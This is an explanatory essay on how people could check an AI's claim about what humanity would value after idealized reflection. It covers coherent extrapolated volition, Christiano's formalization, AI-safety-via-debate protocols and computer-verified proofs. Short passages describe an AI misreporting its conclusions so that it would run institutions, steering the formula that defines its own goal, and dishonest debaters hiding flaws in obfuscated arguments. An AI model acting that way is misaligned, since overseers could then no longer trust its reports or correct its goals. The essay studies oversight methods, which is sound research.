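# How to Check an AI's Claim About What People Would Value After Ideal Reflection

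## The AI's claim and how it could be wrong

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which people reconsider their values with more knowledge, more time and better reasoning than they have. It matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because nobody knows how to write down everything people value. Some researchers have therefore proposed describing the process to a very capable AI, which would work out the result and act on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. Designers specify the AI's goal as the result of a process instead of stating the goal itself. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* briefly defines a typical version, in which the goal is what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

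No human group can carry out the idealized reflection, which may require centuries of thought or better minds than any that exist. So when the AI gives its verdict, which is its claim about what that reflection would conclude, nobody has the real result to compare it with.

Recent proposals still face this difficulty. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such AIs would reflect for themselves rather than predict what people would conclude, but a tester would still need a standard for judging their moral conclusions.

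### From one box to all of humanity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To find Fred's volition, the helper asks what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

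Anyone can check this small extrapolation by opening the boxes. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred's volition is about how to program a safe one. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Different courses of learning would lead him to different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of the people he could become.

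The two cases differ in what Yudkowsky calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person whose volition it is. At short distance, the person would readily agree on hearing the explanation. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, the person finds the result "blankly incomprehensible". We can easily check a short-distance verdict by telling Fred and seeing whether he agrees, but we have no such easy test for a long-distance one.

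Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity's idealized wishes would agree on. In the idealization, people would know more, as Fred does once he learns where the diamond is, and think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. They would also be "more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve is a danger to others, but an inspection of Fred's mind shows that the real motive is hatred. Fred sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so it is not part of Fred's volition. People would also have "grown up farther together", so the extrapolation would include how they influence one another. People's own wishes about how to extrapolate and interpret their wishes would govern the whole procedure,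 which makes the definition recursive.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Yudkowsky considers how strong and settled those wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of another AI that would turn everything into paperclips. Nearly all extrapolated people would want protection from it, so the first AI should protect them. But it should leave people alone on matters like pizza toppings, where they might never agree.

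All this describes the result more than the method. An AI would need an idealization procedure, meaning exact rules for what to add to a person, what to remove, in what order and for how long. Yudkowsky had no such rules in 2004. He wrote that the AI takes what it knows of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces an account of Fred's volition.

### Christiano's construction

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to write the rules down. He thought the result was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. By "precise" he meant that the definition amounts to computer code that would produce a value if run for long enough, although this would take far longer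 than is physically possible.

The construction begins with a model of a person. Researchers record high-resolution data about a real human's sensory inputs and behavior. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the definition then picks out the simplest system that matches the data. Infinitely many systems would match any finite record, so the definition uses simplicity to select one. We can refer to that system without finding it, just as "the smallest prime number with a trillion digits" refers to exactly one number that nobody has written down.

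Next, the definition places the modeled person in a simple virtual environment with an enormously powerful hypothetical computer. There he can make copies of himself, run programs, and think for as long as he likes. The designers leave him every philosophical question they had no time to settle, such as how to weigh other people's wishes against his own. When a reader asked in *What is paul-boxing?* whether the proposal had a name, Christiano said that this part, which he had been calling "explicit" extrapolation, was probably the more important of its two ideas. His definition puts an ordinary person in a favorable place and takes whatever that person eventually decides, whereas Yudkowsky's lists ways to improve a person.

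The process outputs a single number at the end, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The calculation is sealed, but it can score events outside it because the person inside writes a formula that describes the outside world and has a higher value the better things go there. The AI's actions change the world, and so change the value of the formula.

The AI must not be able to influence the choice of formula. If it could, it would have a reason to steer the person toward one that is easy to satisfy. Early readers of the proposal raised this danger, and one answer was to give the process no input from the AI. But the AI could still influence the person inside the process if that person decided to simulate it or to reason about how it would respond to different formulas.

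### Predicting the output

No computer will ever run Christiano's definition, but the AI does not have to run it, because one can often know something about the output of a calculation without performing it. For example, 7 to the power of 1,000 has 846 digits, but its last digit is easy to find. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 1,000 is a multiple of four, so the last digit is 1. The AI would similarly reason about what the person in the virtual environment would conclude, but it would have no such proof and would draw on everything it knew about people.

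The AI can also act while it remains unsure. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good he would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of U. Suppose U runs from 0 to 1 and the AI is choosing between two plans. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the person would rate the bold plan at 1 after reflection, and a 40% chance that he would rate it at 0. It is confident that he would rate the cautious plan at 0.8. The bold plan has an expected utility of only 0.6, so the AI chooses the cautious one. The AI's verdict is therefore a prediction, made with some degree of confidence, about a process that nobody will observe.

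Christiano hoped an AI could make this prediction well because he thought people can already reason about the process to some extent. For instance, they can tell that a thoughtful person with unlimited time would not ask for the destruction of humanity. An AI at least as clever as its designers should be able to tell this too, and could learn more by watching people and asking them questions.

He attached the condition that the process must work, and for the reasons its designers believe it works. Suppose the designers expect a good answer because the person inside is careful and has time to correct mistakes, but the code would actually produce its answer through some quirk of the model. Their understanding of careful people would then not help them predict the real output. A more perceptive AI would predict the product of the quirk, but the designers would probably find a less perceptive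 AI more convincing because it would predict the answer they hoped for.

Christiano later gave two reasons for moving away from the 2012 version. An AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition, and hypothetical people in very strange circumstances might reach different conclusions from real people. His later formulation relies on predictions about people living in the real world under the protection of their AI.

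Another complaint was about a related scheme, in which a program infers a person's values from their behavior. The critic pointed out that nothing would reveal an error in the inference procedure, so the designers must get a great deal of psychology right at the first attempt. By contrast, if an AI predicts what someone will say tomorrow, its designers can check the prediction by tomorrow evening and correct the AI if it was wrong. Errors in Christiano's construction would also go undetected, because the person whose decision would settle the matter never exists.

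### Three kinds of error, and a question about obedience

Yudkowsky remarks that if the distant future humans an AI models turned out to value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone today could understand, this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If an AI did announce such a verdict, the verdict could be correct, or it could be wrong in any of three ways, and the announcement would look the same in every case.

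A definition error occurs when the idealization procedure does not capture what its designers meant. In Yudkowsky's example, someone could attach the label "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that replaces Fred with an imaginary potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, but the process still would not reveal what Fred wants.

Christiano gives a less obvious case in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. He defines a person's considered judgment on a question Q as the answer the person would give after a few days of work, with the help of an oracle J that instantly gives the person's considered judgment on any other question. If R(J, Q) is the answer the person reaches with J's help, the oracle fits the definition when J(Q) = R(J, Q) for every question, so that further reflection changes nothing. But some text V might make anyone who reads it answer V to whatever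 question they are considering. An oracle that always returns V would then satisfy the equation. Christiano thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely, and expects that careful scrutiny at each step could catch milder versions. Still, an AI that worked out this oracle's answers and reported V would have followed its instructions exactly.

In a computation error, the definition is sound but the AI is wrong about what the definition would produce. The same essay shows how such an error can go undetected in testing. Christiano imagines a system that learns to predict his considered judgments from his answers to randomly generated questions. Nearly all random strings of text are gibberish, so a system that handles 99.999% of these questions correctly could still be wrong about every question that makes sense. His remedy is to train the system on the kinds of question it will face. That works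 when a person can produce the correct answer to a training question in a few days, but not when the answer would take a thousand years of reflection, because nobody could supply it.

A reporting error is a mismatch between what the AI worked out and what it states. For example, the AI might conclude that people would, after reflection, want to keep control of their institutions, but report that they would want the AI to run them. The cause could be deception or, more innocently, summarizing. The AI might conclude that people would favor a policy under four conditions, but the one-line summary that officials read omits the conditions.

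Common sense catches some of these errors. According to Arbital, if an algorithm for CEV reported that people have no coherent wish to avoid death by paperclip-making machine, that would be a sign that the designers had construed volition in a silly way. The cheesecake verdict is harder to dismiss, since people have only weak reasons to expect the opposite. CEV is useful because reflection may overturn some of what people now believe, so rejecting every surprising verdict would remove that benefit along with the risk.

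Whether people should obey a correct verdict is a separate question. Yudkowsky imagines a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing and obey, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky does not call this helping Fred. Yet he also holds that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people extrapolate one another's wishes unreliably and are too fond of interfering for other people's good. A perfectly accurate extrapolation of Fred's wishes would remove the worry about reliability, but someone might still think that the decision belongs to Fred as he is now, and no check on the AI's accuracy can settle that disagreement.

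### What a check is worth

Nobody can observe the right answer, so people can only check the AI's verdict indirectly. They might examine the AI's reasons, compare its verdict with another system's, or see whether a panel of citizens approves. The usefulness of a check depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a right verdict is to pass than a wrong one.

Likelihood ratio = P(pass, if right) ÷ P(pass, if wrong)

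Under the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds that the verdict is right after it passes the check equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose people initially think the verdict has a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a right verdict would pass 90% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3. A pass therefore raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the verdict fails, the ratio uses the chances of failure, which are 10% for a right verdict and 70% for a wrong one. That ratio is 1/7, so the odds fall to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3%.

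A check can be nearly useless even if right verdicts almost always pass it. If 95% of right verdicts and 90% of wrong ones pass, the ratio of the two rates is barely above 1, so a pass raises a 20% belief that the verdict is right to only 21%. Anyone relying on the check needs to know how often wrong verdicts pass, and a persuasive AI may make them pass more often.

A check may catch one of the three kinds of error and miss the others. For example, a very good lie detector for AI might let through only one reporting error in ten and never reject an honest report. The starting shares here are invented for illustration.

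| State of the verdict | Share before the check | Chance of passing | Share after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 100% | 22% |
| Definition error | 40% | 100% | 44% |
| Computation error | 30% | 100% | 33% |
| Reporting error | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The detector almost rules out the possibility that the AI is misreporting its result, but it raises confidence in the verdict by only two percentage points, because an AI can honestly report a wrong calculation or a correct calculation from a bad definition. The detector would be far more useful if designers had already dealt with definition and computation errors by other means.

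Two checks with a ratio of 3 each would together multiply the odds by 9, but only if they fail independently. If a wrong verdict that passes one check is likely to pass the other too, passing both is little more evidence than passing one. Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If designers discard any definition of CEV whose verdict fails a test and then try another, and the test passes 10% of wrong verdicts, the chance that at least one of twelve bad definitions passes is 1 − 0.9¹², about 72%. Arbital warns against this practice because the attempt that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

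Engineers can usually measure these pass rates by trying a check on cases with known answers, but no such cases exist for long-distance verdicts. They can measure how a check performs on easier questions and argue that the result carries over, and much of the dispute about verification is about whether it does. How sure people need to be also depends on what the AI proposes to do. Yudkowsky wanted much higher standards for a verdict that directs humanity toward a particular future than for one that warns against a mistake. He also wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer when the extrapolation became too unpredictable ("spread") or self-contradictory ("muddle").

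### Six views

There are six main views about what people could do with a verdict they cannot compare with the truth.

- The AI could supply its reasons as a certificate, extra material that makes an answer much easier to check than to find, and people could judge the verdict by those.
- People could trust the verdict as they trust an unsurveyable computation, one too long or complex for any person to follow, on the strength of what they know about the machine and the method.
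- They could accept it as moral testimony, taking the say-so of a moral expert as a reason for belief even though they cannot check it.
- They could leave the verdict unproved but have someone look at the outcome and stop it if necessary, the role that Yudkowsky gave to a "Last Judge".
- Some philosophers hold that hearing the answer from an AI cannot replace reflecting for oneself, and some add that no idealization procedure has a privileged claim to define the answer.
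- Epistemic proceduralists hold that a decision binds people because it came from an acceptable procedure that tends to get things right, so a correct verdict from a private calculation could still lack authority.

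## Checking the answer through its reasons

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Most people would have to try one divisor after another to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check 83 and 97 with a single multiplication. No published method can factor a suitably chosen number of several hundred digits on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time, but a phone can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly.

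The two factors are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. No false pair can pass the check, even if a liar supplies it, so the likelihood ratio is effectively infinite. It also doesn't matter how the supplier found the factors. If an AI could provide an equally good certificate for its verdict about idealized reflection, people could accept the verdict without trusting the AI.

A claim about what people would conclude after centuries of thought has no obvious equivalent of the two factors. The case for certificates therefore draws on computer science results on how a weak checker can confirm claims that have no short proof.

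### Proof by questioning

Suppose a color-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, she answers correctly every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he can be nearly certain that the colors differ, although he still cannot see the difference.

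This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier asks unpredictable questions of a powerful prover that may be lying. In 1992 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a prover of unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A verifier can therefore confirm the results of some calculations that it could never finish by itself.

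Shamir's technique can check very long calculations, but it translates every step into algebra, so the verifier needs the exact rule for each step. A long reflection that relies on human judgment can't supply those rules. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, human judgment is a black box. A person can tell us whether a reason is good, but nobody can write down the rule that produced the answer. IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult a black box. A definition written entirely as code, like Christiano's, would avoid this problem, but the prover would then have to carry out the whole calculation, which no computer can do.

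### Two AIs and a judge

Adding a second prover avoids the black-box problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information, and developers train both AIs to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know every fact about both places, because each AI has a reason to raise the fact that most damages the other's case.

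Irving and colleagues describe how a longer exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. A judge alone can settle only questions that are easy to answer. With one AI proposing answers, the judge can also settle questions like factoring, where the answer is easy to check. Each further round of objection and reply adds harder questions, and if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE under perfect play. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that this theorem, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the calculation queries a black box. The judge does not have to read the whole exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) contains a proof that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

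The 2018 theorem assumes AIs with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can settle whether that is true.

### One wrong step in a trillion

An example shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose for now that a computer could run an idealization procedure in 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 1.1 trillion. Each step takes the current state, meaning everything the simulated people believe, value and remember, and produces the next one. Alice and Bob both run the program. Alice reports that the people end up wanting to keep their political institutions, but Bob reports that they end up wanting to replace them. A judge who repeated the run at one step per second would need about 35,000 years.

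*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation, a much faster way to settle such a dispute. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. In our example, each AI computes a fingerprint of its record up to each step, so once the two records differ, all their later fingerprints differ. Each AI then combines its trillion fingerprints into a single one and gives that to the judge. This commits the AI to its record, because a changed record would no longer match the fingerprint the judge holds.

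The two records match at the start and differ at the end. The judge asks both AIs for their fingerprints at the halfway point. If these match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The judge then repeats the check on the half that contains the first difference. Suppose the records first differ at step 700 billion.

| Round | Step the judge asks about | Do the fingerprints match? | Steps left to search |
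|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 549,755,813,888 | Yes | 549,755,813,888 |
| 2 | 824,633,720,832 | No | 274,877,906,944 |
| 3 | 687,194,767,360 | Yes | 137,438,953,472 |
| 4 | 755,914,244,096 | No | 68,719,476,736 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 40 | 699,999,999,999 | Yes | 1 |

After 40 rounds, the AIs agree about everything up to step 699,999,999,999 and disagree about the next step. Perhaps a simulated woman hears an argument that nobody is bound by promises to the dead, and she rejects it in Alice's record but accepts it in Bob's. The judge starts from the last state the AIs agree on and runs the program for one step. If the woman rejects the argument, Bob's record is wrong. Doubling the length of the reflection would add only one round.

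The method needs each step to be fully specified, so that the same state always leads to the same next state. Even ordinary AI programs fail this condition, because computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted refereed delegation to AI programs and wrote software that makes different chips add numbers in the same order. The software made a language model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) take about 60% longer to run.

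At least one of the AIs must also be honest. If they tell different lies, the judge will expose one lie and accept the other. If both report the same false ending, they don't disagree, so the judge checks nothing.

Finally, the judge must be able to decide whether a single step is correct, which is difficult when the subject is values. A judge with a computer can check an arithmetic operation, but doing so doesn't help establish whether anyone reflected well. That depends on steps like "she considered the argument and was right to reject it", which no program can check.

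### What a proof of execution proves

Cryptography offers a way to avoid using the second AI. A computer can produce a short mathematical proof that a particular program, run on a particular input, gave a particular output. The main obstacle is the extra computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts it at typically a thousand times the original computation or more. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds for each token, or fragment of text, from a model with 7 billion parameters.

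Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking less. The company running the model commits to the activity of every neuron in it, and the customer checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. This should reveal whether the company substituted a model that behaves very differently, but it does not prove that every step was correct.

Even a perfect proof of execution would show only that the program ran. Anchuri and colleagues note that the two sides must first agree on which function the program is supposed to compute. Yudkowsky's potted-plant procedure is a definition error, but it could still come with a perfect proof of execution.

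Another gap arises because the AI will only predict the result of the idealization procedure. A proof of execution would show that nobody tampered with the predicting program or its output, but not that the prediction was right or that the AI had honestly stated what it worked out. The halving method has the same gap, since there is no trillion-step record for Alice and Bob to compare. They can instead offer the judge an argument about how the reflection would go.

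### Letting people judge the disputed step

Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, applies to arguments of this kind. Alice writes out a complete argument for its answer, Bob points to one place where it sees a mistake, and a human judges only that place. Each AI can also question separate copies of the other, which makes it harder to tell a consistent lie.

Their theorem covers any answer that people could confirm by reading and judging a full written argument, however much reflection that would take. With two competing AIs, the amount of human judgment needed stays constant as the argument grows. The honest AI needs to do only a little more work than going through the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Of the results described so far, this one comes closest to a certificate for a moral verdict.

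The theorem assumes that a complete argument of manageable length exists, with every step simple enough for a person to judge. That may be false for long-distance verdicts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the general problem that a chain of reasoning short enough for an AI to follow may be far too long to write out in steps people can judge.

The theorem also assumes that the AIs can predict human judgments very accurately, and that those judgments are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people answer some questions wrongly. Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to persuade the judge otherwise. This weakness matters here because people want an idealized verdict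 partly to learn where their present beliefs are wrong.

### Acceptable steps, unacceptable result

Looking for the wrong step fails if no single step is wrong. Irving and colleagues noticed that this can happen whenever a process involves chance. Suppose a simulated woman has 1,000 conversations about punishment, and each is equally likely to make her slightly stricter or slightly more lenient. A dishonest AI could present a record in which she becomes stricter every time. Each step is plausible, but the chance of all 1,000 making her stricter is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

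Doubly-efficient debate remedies this by having both AIs help select each outcome. At each step, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and then each AI contributes a number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers, drop any whole part, and use what remains to select the outcome. If either AI picks its number at random, the result is random, so Alice cannot choose the woman's luck. If Bob thinks Alice has stated a wrong probability, Bob stops the debate, and the judge checks the figure by collecting human answers to the disputed question.

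Small errors in the probabilities could still add up over many steps, so the theorem assumes that the process is stable. For some number K, changing the probabilities of human answers by at most δ must change the probability of the final conclusion by less than K × δ. The amount of human judgment required grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. With the published constants, K = 1 would require roughly 20 million human answers about the disputed step. Those constants were chosen for the proof and could probably be much lower. But if small early differences in a reflection lead people to very different values, K would be large whatever the constants.

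Drift can also happen without chance or dishonesty. Suppose each step of a reflection makes people care 0.1% less about the suffering of strangers, and a judge who sees only that step approves it because the change is so small. After 5,000 steps, less than 1% of the original concern remains. Under the theorems, whatever follows from acceptable steps counts as correct, so none of them would rule out this result.

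*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a stricter requirement that could help. A system would register a new value only if it was a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" on another. For example, the new value might correct an error or omission in the old one, or settle a conflict between two values by explaining when each should take priority. Someone torn between honesty and tact might adopt respect for the people she talks to, which accounts for both. Under this rule, the slide toward indifference would stop at the first step unless someone could say what was mistaken about caring 0.1% more. The list of corrections would also be a certificate that people could read.

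The requirement blocks changes made for no reason, but it does not guarantee that the remaining changes lead to good values. For example, someone who lives by keeping promises might notice that she has ignored the consequences of her actions and start to weigh them. Then she sees that weighing consequences lets her use people as tools, so she adopts a rule about rights. That rule leaves out what she owes to particular people, so she returns to keeping promises, even though each change corrected an omission.

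A designer could rule out such circles by requiring every new value to preserve all earlier corrections, but the judge would then have to compare each step with the whole history, losing the advantage of checking one step at a time. It is also unclear who should decide what counts as an improvement. Edelman and colleagues judge improvement from the point of view of the person who holds the value, but by step 5,000 that person has revised her values 4,999 times, and people today might not accept her standards.

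### Flaws that neither side can find

An argument may contain a false step that neither AI can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this in 2020 when they tested debate with human judges and debaters. They reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had no fix for them.

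Factoring is again the clearest example. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A fast procedure called the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both AIs know that Alice is lying. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob chooses a range to challenge, Alice divides that range into ten, and they repeat this until a single number remains for the judge to check. Bob wins only if that number is a factor, and no known method can find one quickly.

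The trillion-step dispute was easy to settle because both AIs held complete records and could compare them. An argument about a reflection nobody has run may resemble the dispute over factors more closely. Suppose Alice claims that no consideration would change people's minds about a policy, and sorts all possible considerations into ten families. Bob may have good evidence that people usually reverse such views after long thought, but be unable to name the consideration that would persuade them.

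Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead lets Bob express uncertainty. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. Alice earns a reward by showing that one of Bob's estimates is too high or too low. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, neither AI knows which, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice cannot tell which estimate is badly wrong, so Alice earns very little. Bob can still say that the main claim is false, because it needs all ten subclaims to be true.

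The two halves of the theorem have different assumptions. For an honest Alice to win, it must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if a quarter of those studies are flawed, so a 25% chance of error in each could be enough to make the conclusion certain to change, and ρ is 4.

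Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice even if the argument is unstable, but he needs more computing power than she has. The amount he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, one factor in the proof's bound is about a billion, so each claim must have only a few subclaims.

These assumptions favor arguments that combine many independent considerations. In an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims, a 10% chance of error in each could undermine the conclusion, so ρ is 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The larger number is no better than challenging subclaims at random. Many philosophical arguments depend on every premise like this. The protocol rejects correct but delicate arguments along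 with false ones, so a rejected verdict could still be right.

The theorem is also about averages. It gives AIs an incentive to answer correctly across many questions, but it does not guarantee that the judge will identify the right answer to any particular one. A verdict about what humanity would want answers a single question with very high stakes. A faulty definition of stability also led to an error in the main result of an earlier preprint, and the July 2026 version corrects this error.

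### Checking a single AI

Chen and colleagues think that debate assumes too much, because it needs two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. They give interactive proofs that need only one AI, for conclusions that would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgments behind them changed. The judge can then check a random sample of those judgments. In one version, the sample size scales inversely with the fraction, so a conclusion that survives changes in 1% of the judgments needs on the order of 100 checks.

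Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every calculation that consults a black box. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues consider their condition natural because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn would mean little. They suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

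A moral verdict could easily fail this condition. The question of whether animal suffering matters might come up once in a long argument and decide the outcome, and a random sample would probably miss it. Asking more people would not help if they all shared the same mistake.

Two other papers raise practical problems for any certificate. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that debates with an efficient honest opponent cannot in general keep the supporting evidence secret from the judge and the opponent. That would matter if the evidence included detailed records of real people's minds. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on AI supervision should focus on what AIs can learn through debate, since a certificate may exist without any AI learning to produce it.

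The final check in the factoring example is a multiplication, whose result does not depend on anyone's opinion, but in a debate about values it is a person's answer to a small moral question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), like the other theoretical work on debate, represents that person as a function that returns yes or no for each question. The mathematics can show that a verdict follows from those answers, but it takes the answers as given.

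## Trusting a computation nobody can follow

People already rely on results whose reasoning nobody has followed in full. For half a century, mathematicians have accepted theorems whose proofs depend on computations too long for a person to check, and governments plan for a future climate they know about mainly from simulations. If this trust is reasonable, it might also be reasonable to trust an AI's verdict about what people would value after ideal reflection.

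### The four-color theorem

In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that regions sharing a border never match. If any maps needed five colors, one of them would have the fewest regions. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand small arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that any map that needed five colors and contained one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colors. People could check the rest of the argument, but nobody could repeat the computer's roughly 1,200 hours of work by hand.

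The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-color theorem changes what counts as a proof. A mathematician can go through a traditional proof and see that the conclusion follows. For the four-color theorem, part of the evidence was that a computer had produced a certain result, which Tymoczko compared to the outcome of an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts announcing results that he says he has checked himself, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, except that people had good evidence that computers are reliable.

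Tyler Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to accept what a source presents as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt. They don't first need evidence that the source is reliable, just as someone doing a long sum doesn't need evidence that her memory works. Someone reading a computer's printout needs her eyes, but her eyesight is not part of her justification for believing the theorem. On this view, a theorem learned from a computer can be ordinary mathematical knowledge rather than an experimental finding.

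Burge's entitlement would not help much with an AI's verdict, because it lapses when people have a reason for doubt. They would have one here, since there could be an error in the definition, the computation or the report, so they would need the kind of evidence that Tymoczko asked for.

### From referees to a proof checker

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof had roughly 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years of work, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations.

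Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied* says Hales started the project because the original proof involved too much software for people to verify. The formal version, finished in 2014, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Georges Gonthier had already produced a formal proof of the four-color theorem in 2005.

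Software for writing formal proofs relies on a kernel, a comparatively small program that checks each step. A formal proof is therefore a kind of certificate, and anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the special-purpose programs that Hales's referees couldn't fully check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Formal proof now lets mathematicians be sure of a theorem before any of them understands why it is true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, without a paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres,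 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The communities did not have to follow Alpöge's argument, but they had to make sure that the code proved the right statement and that the checking software worked.

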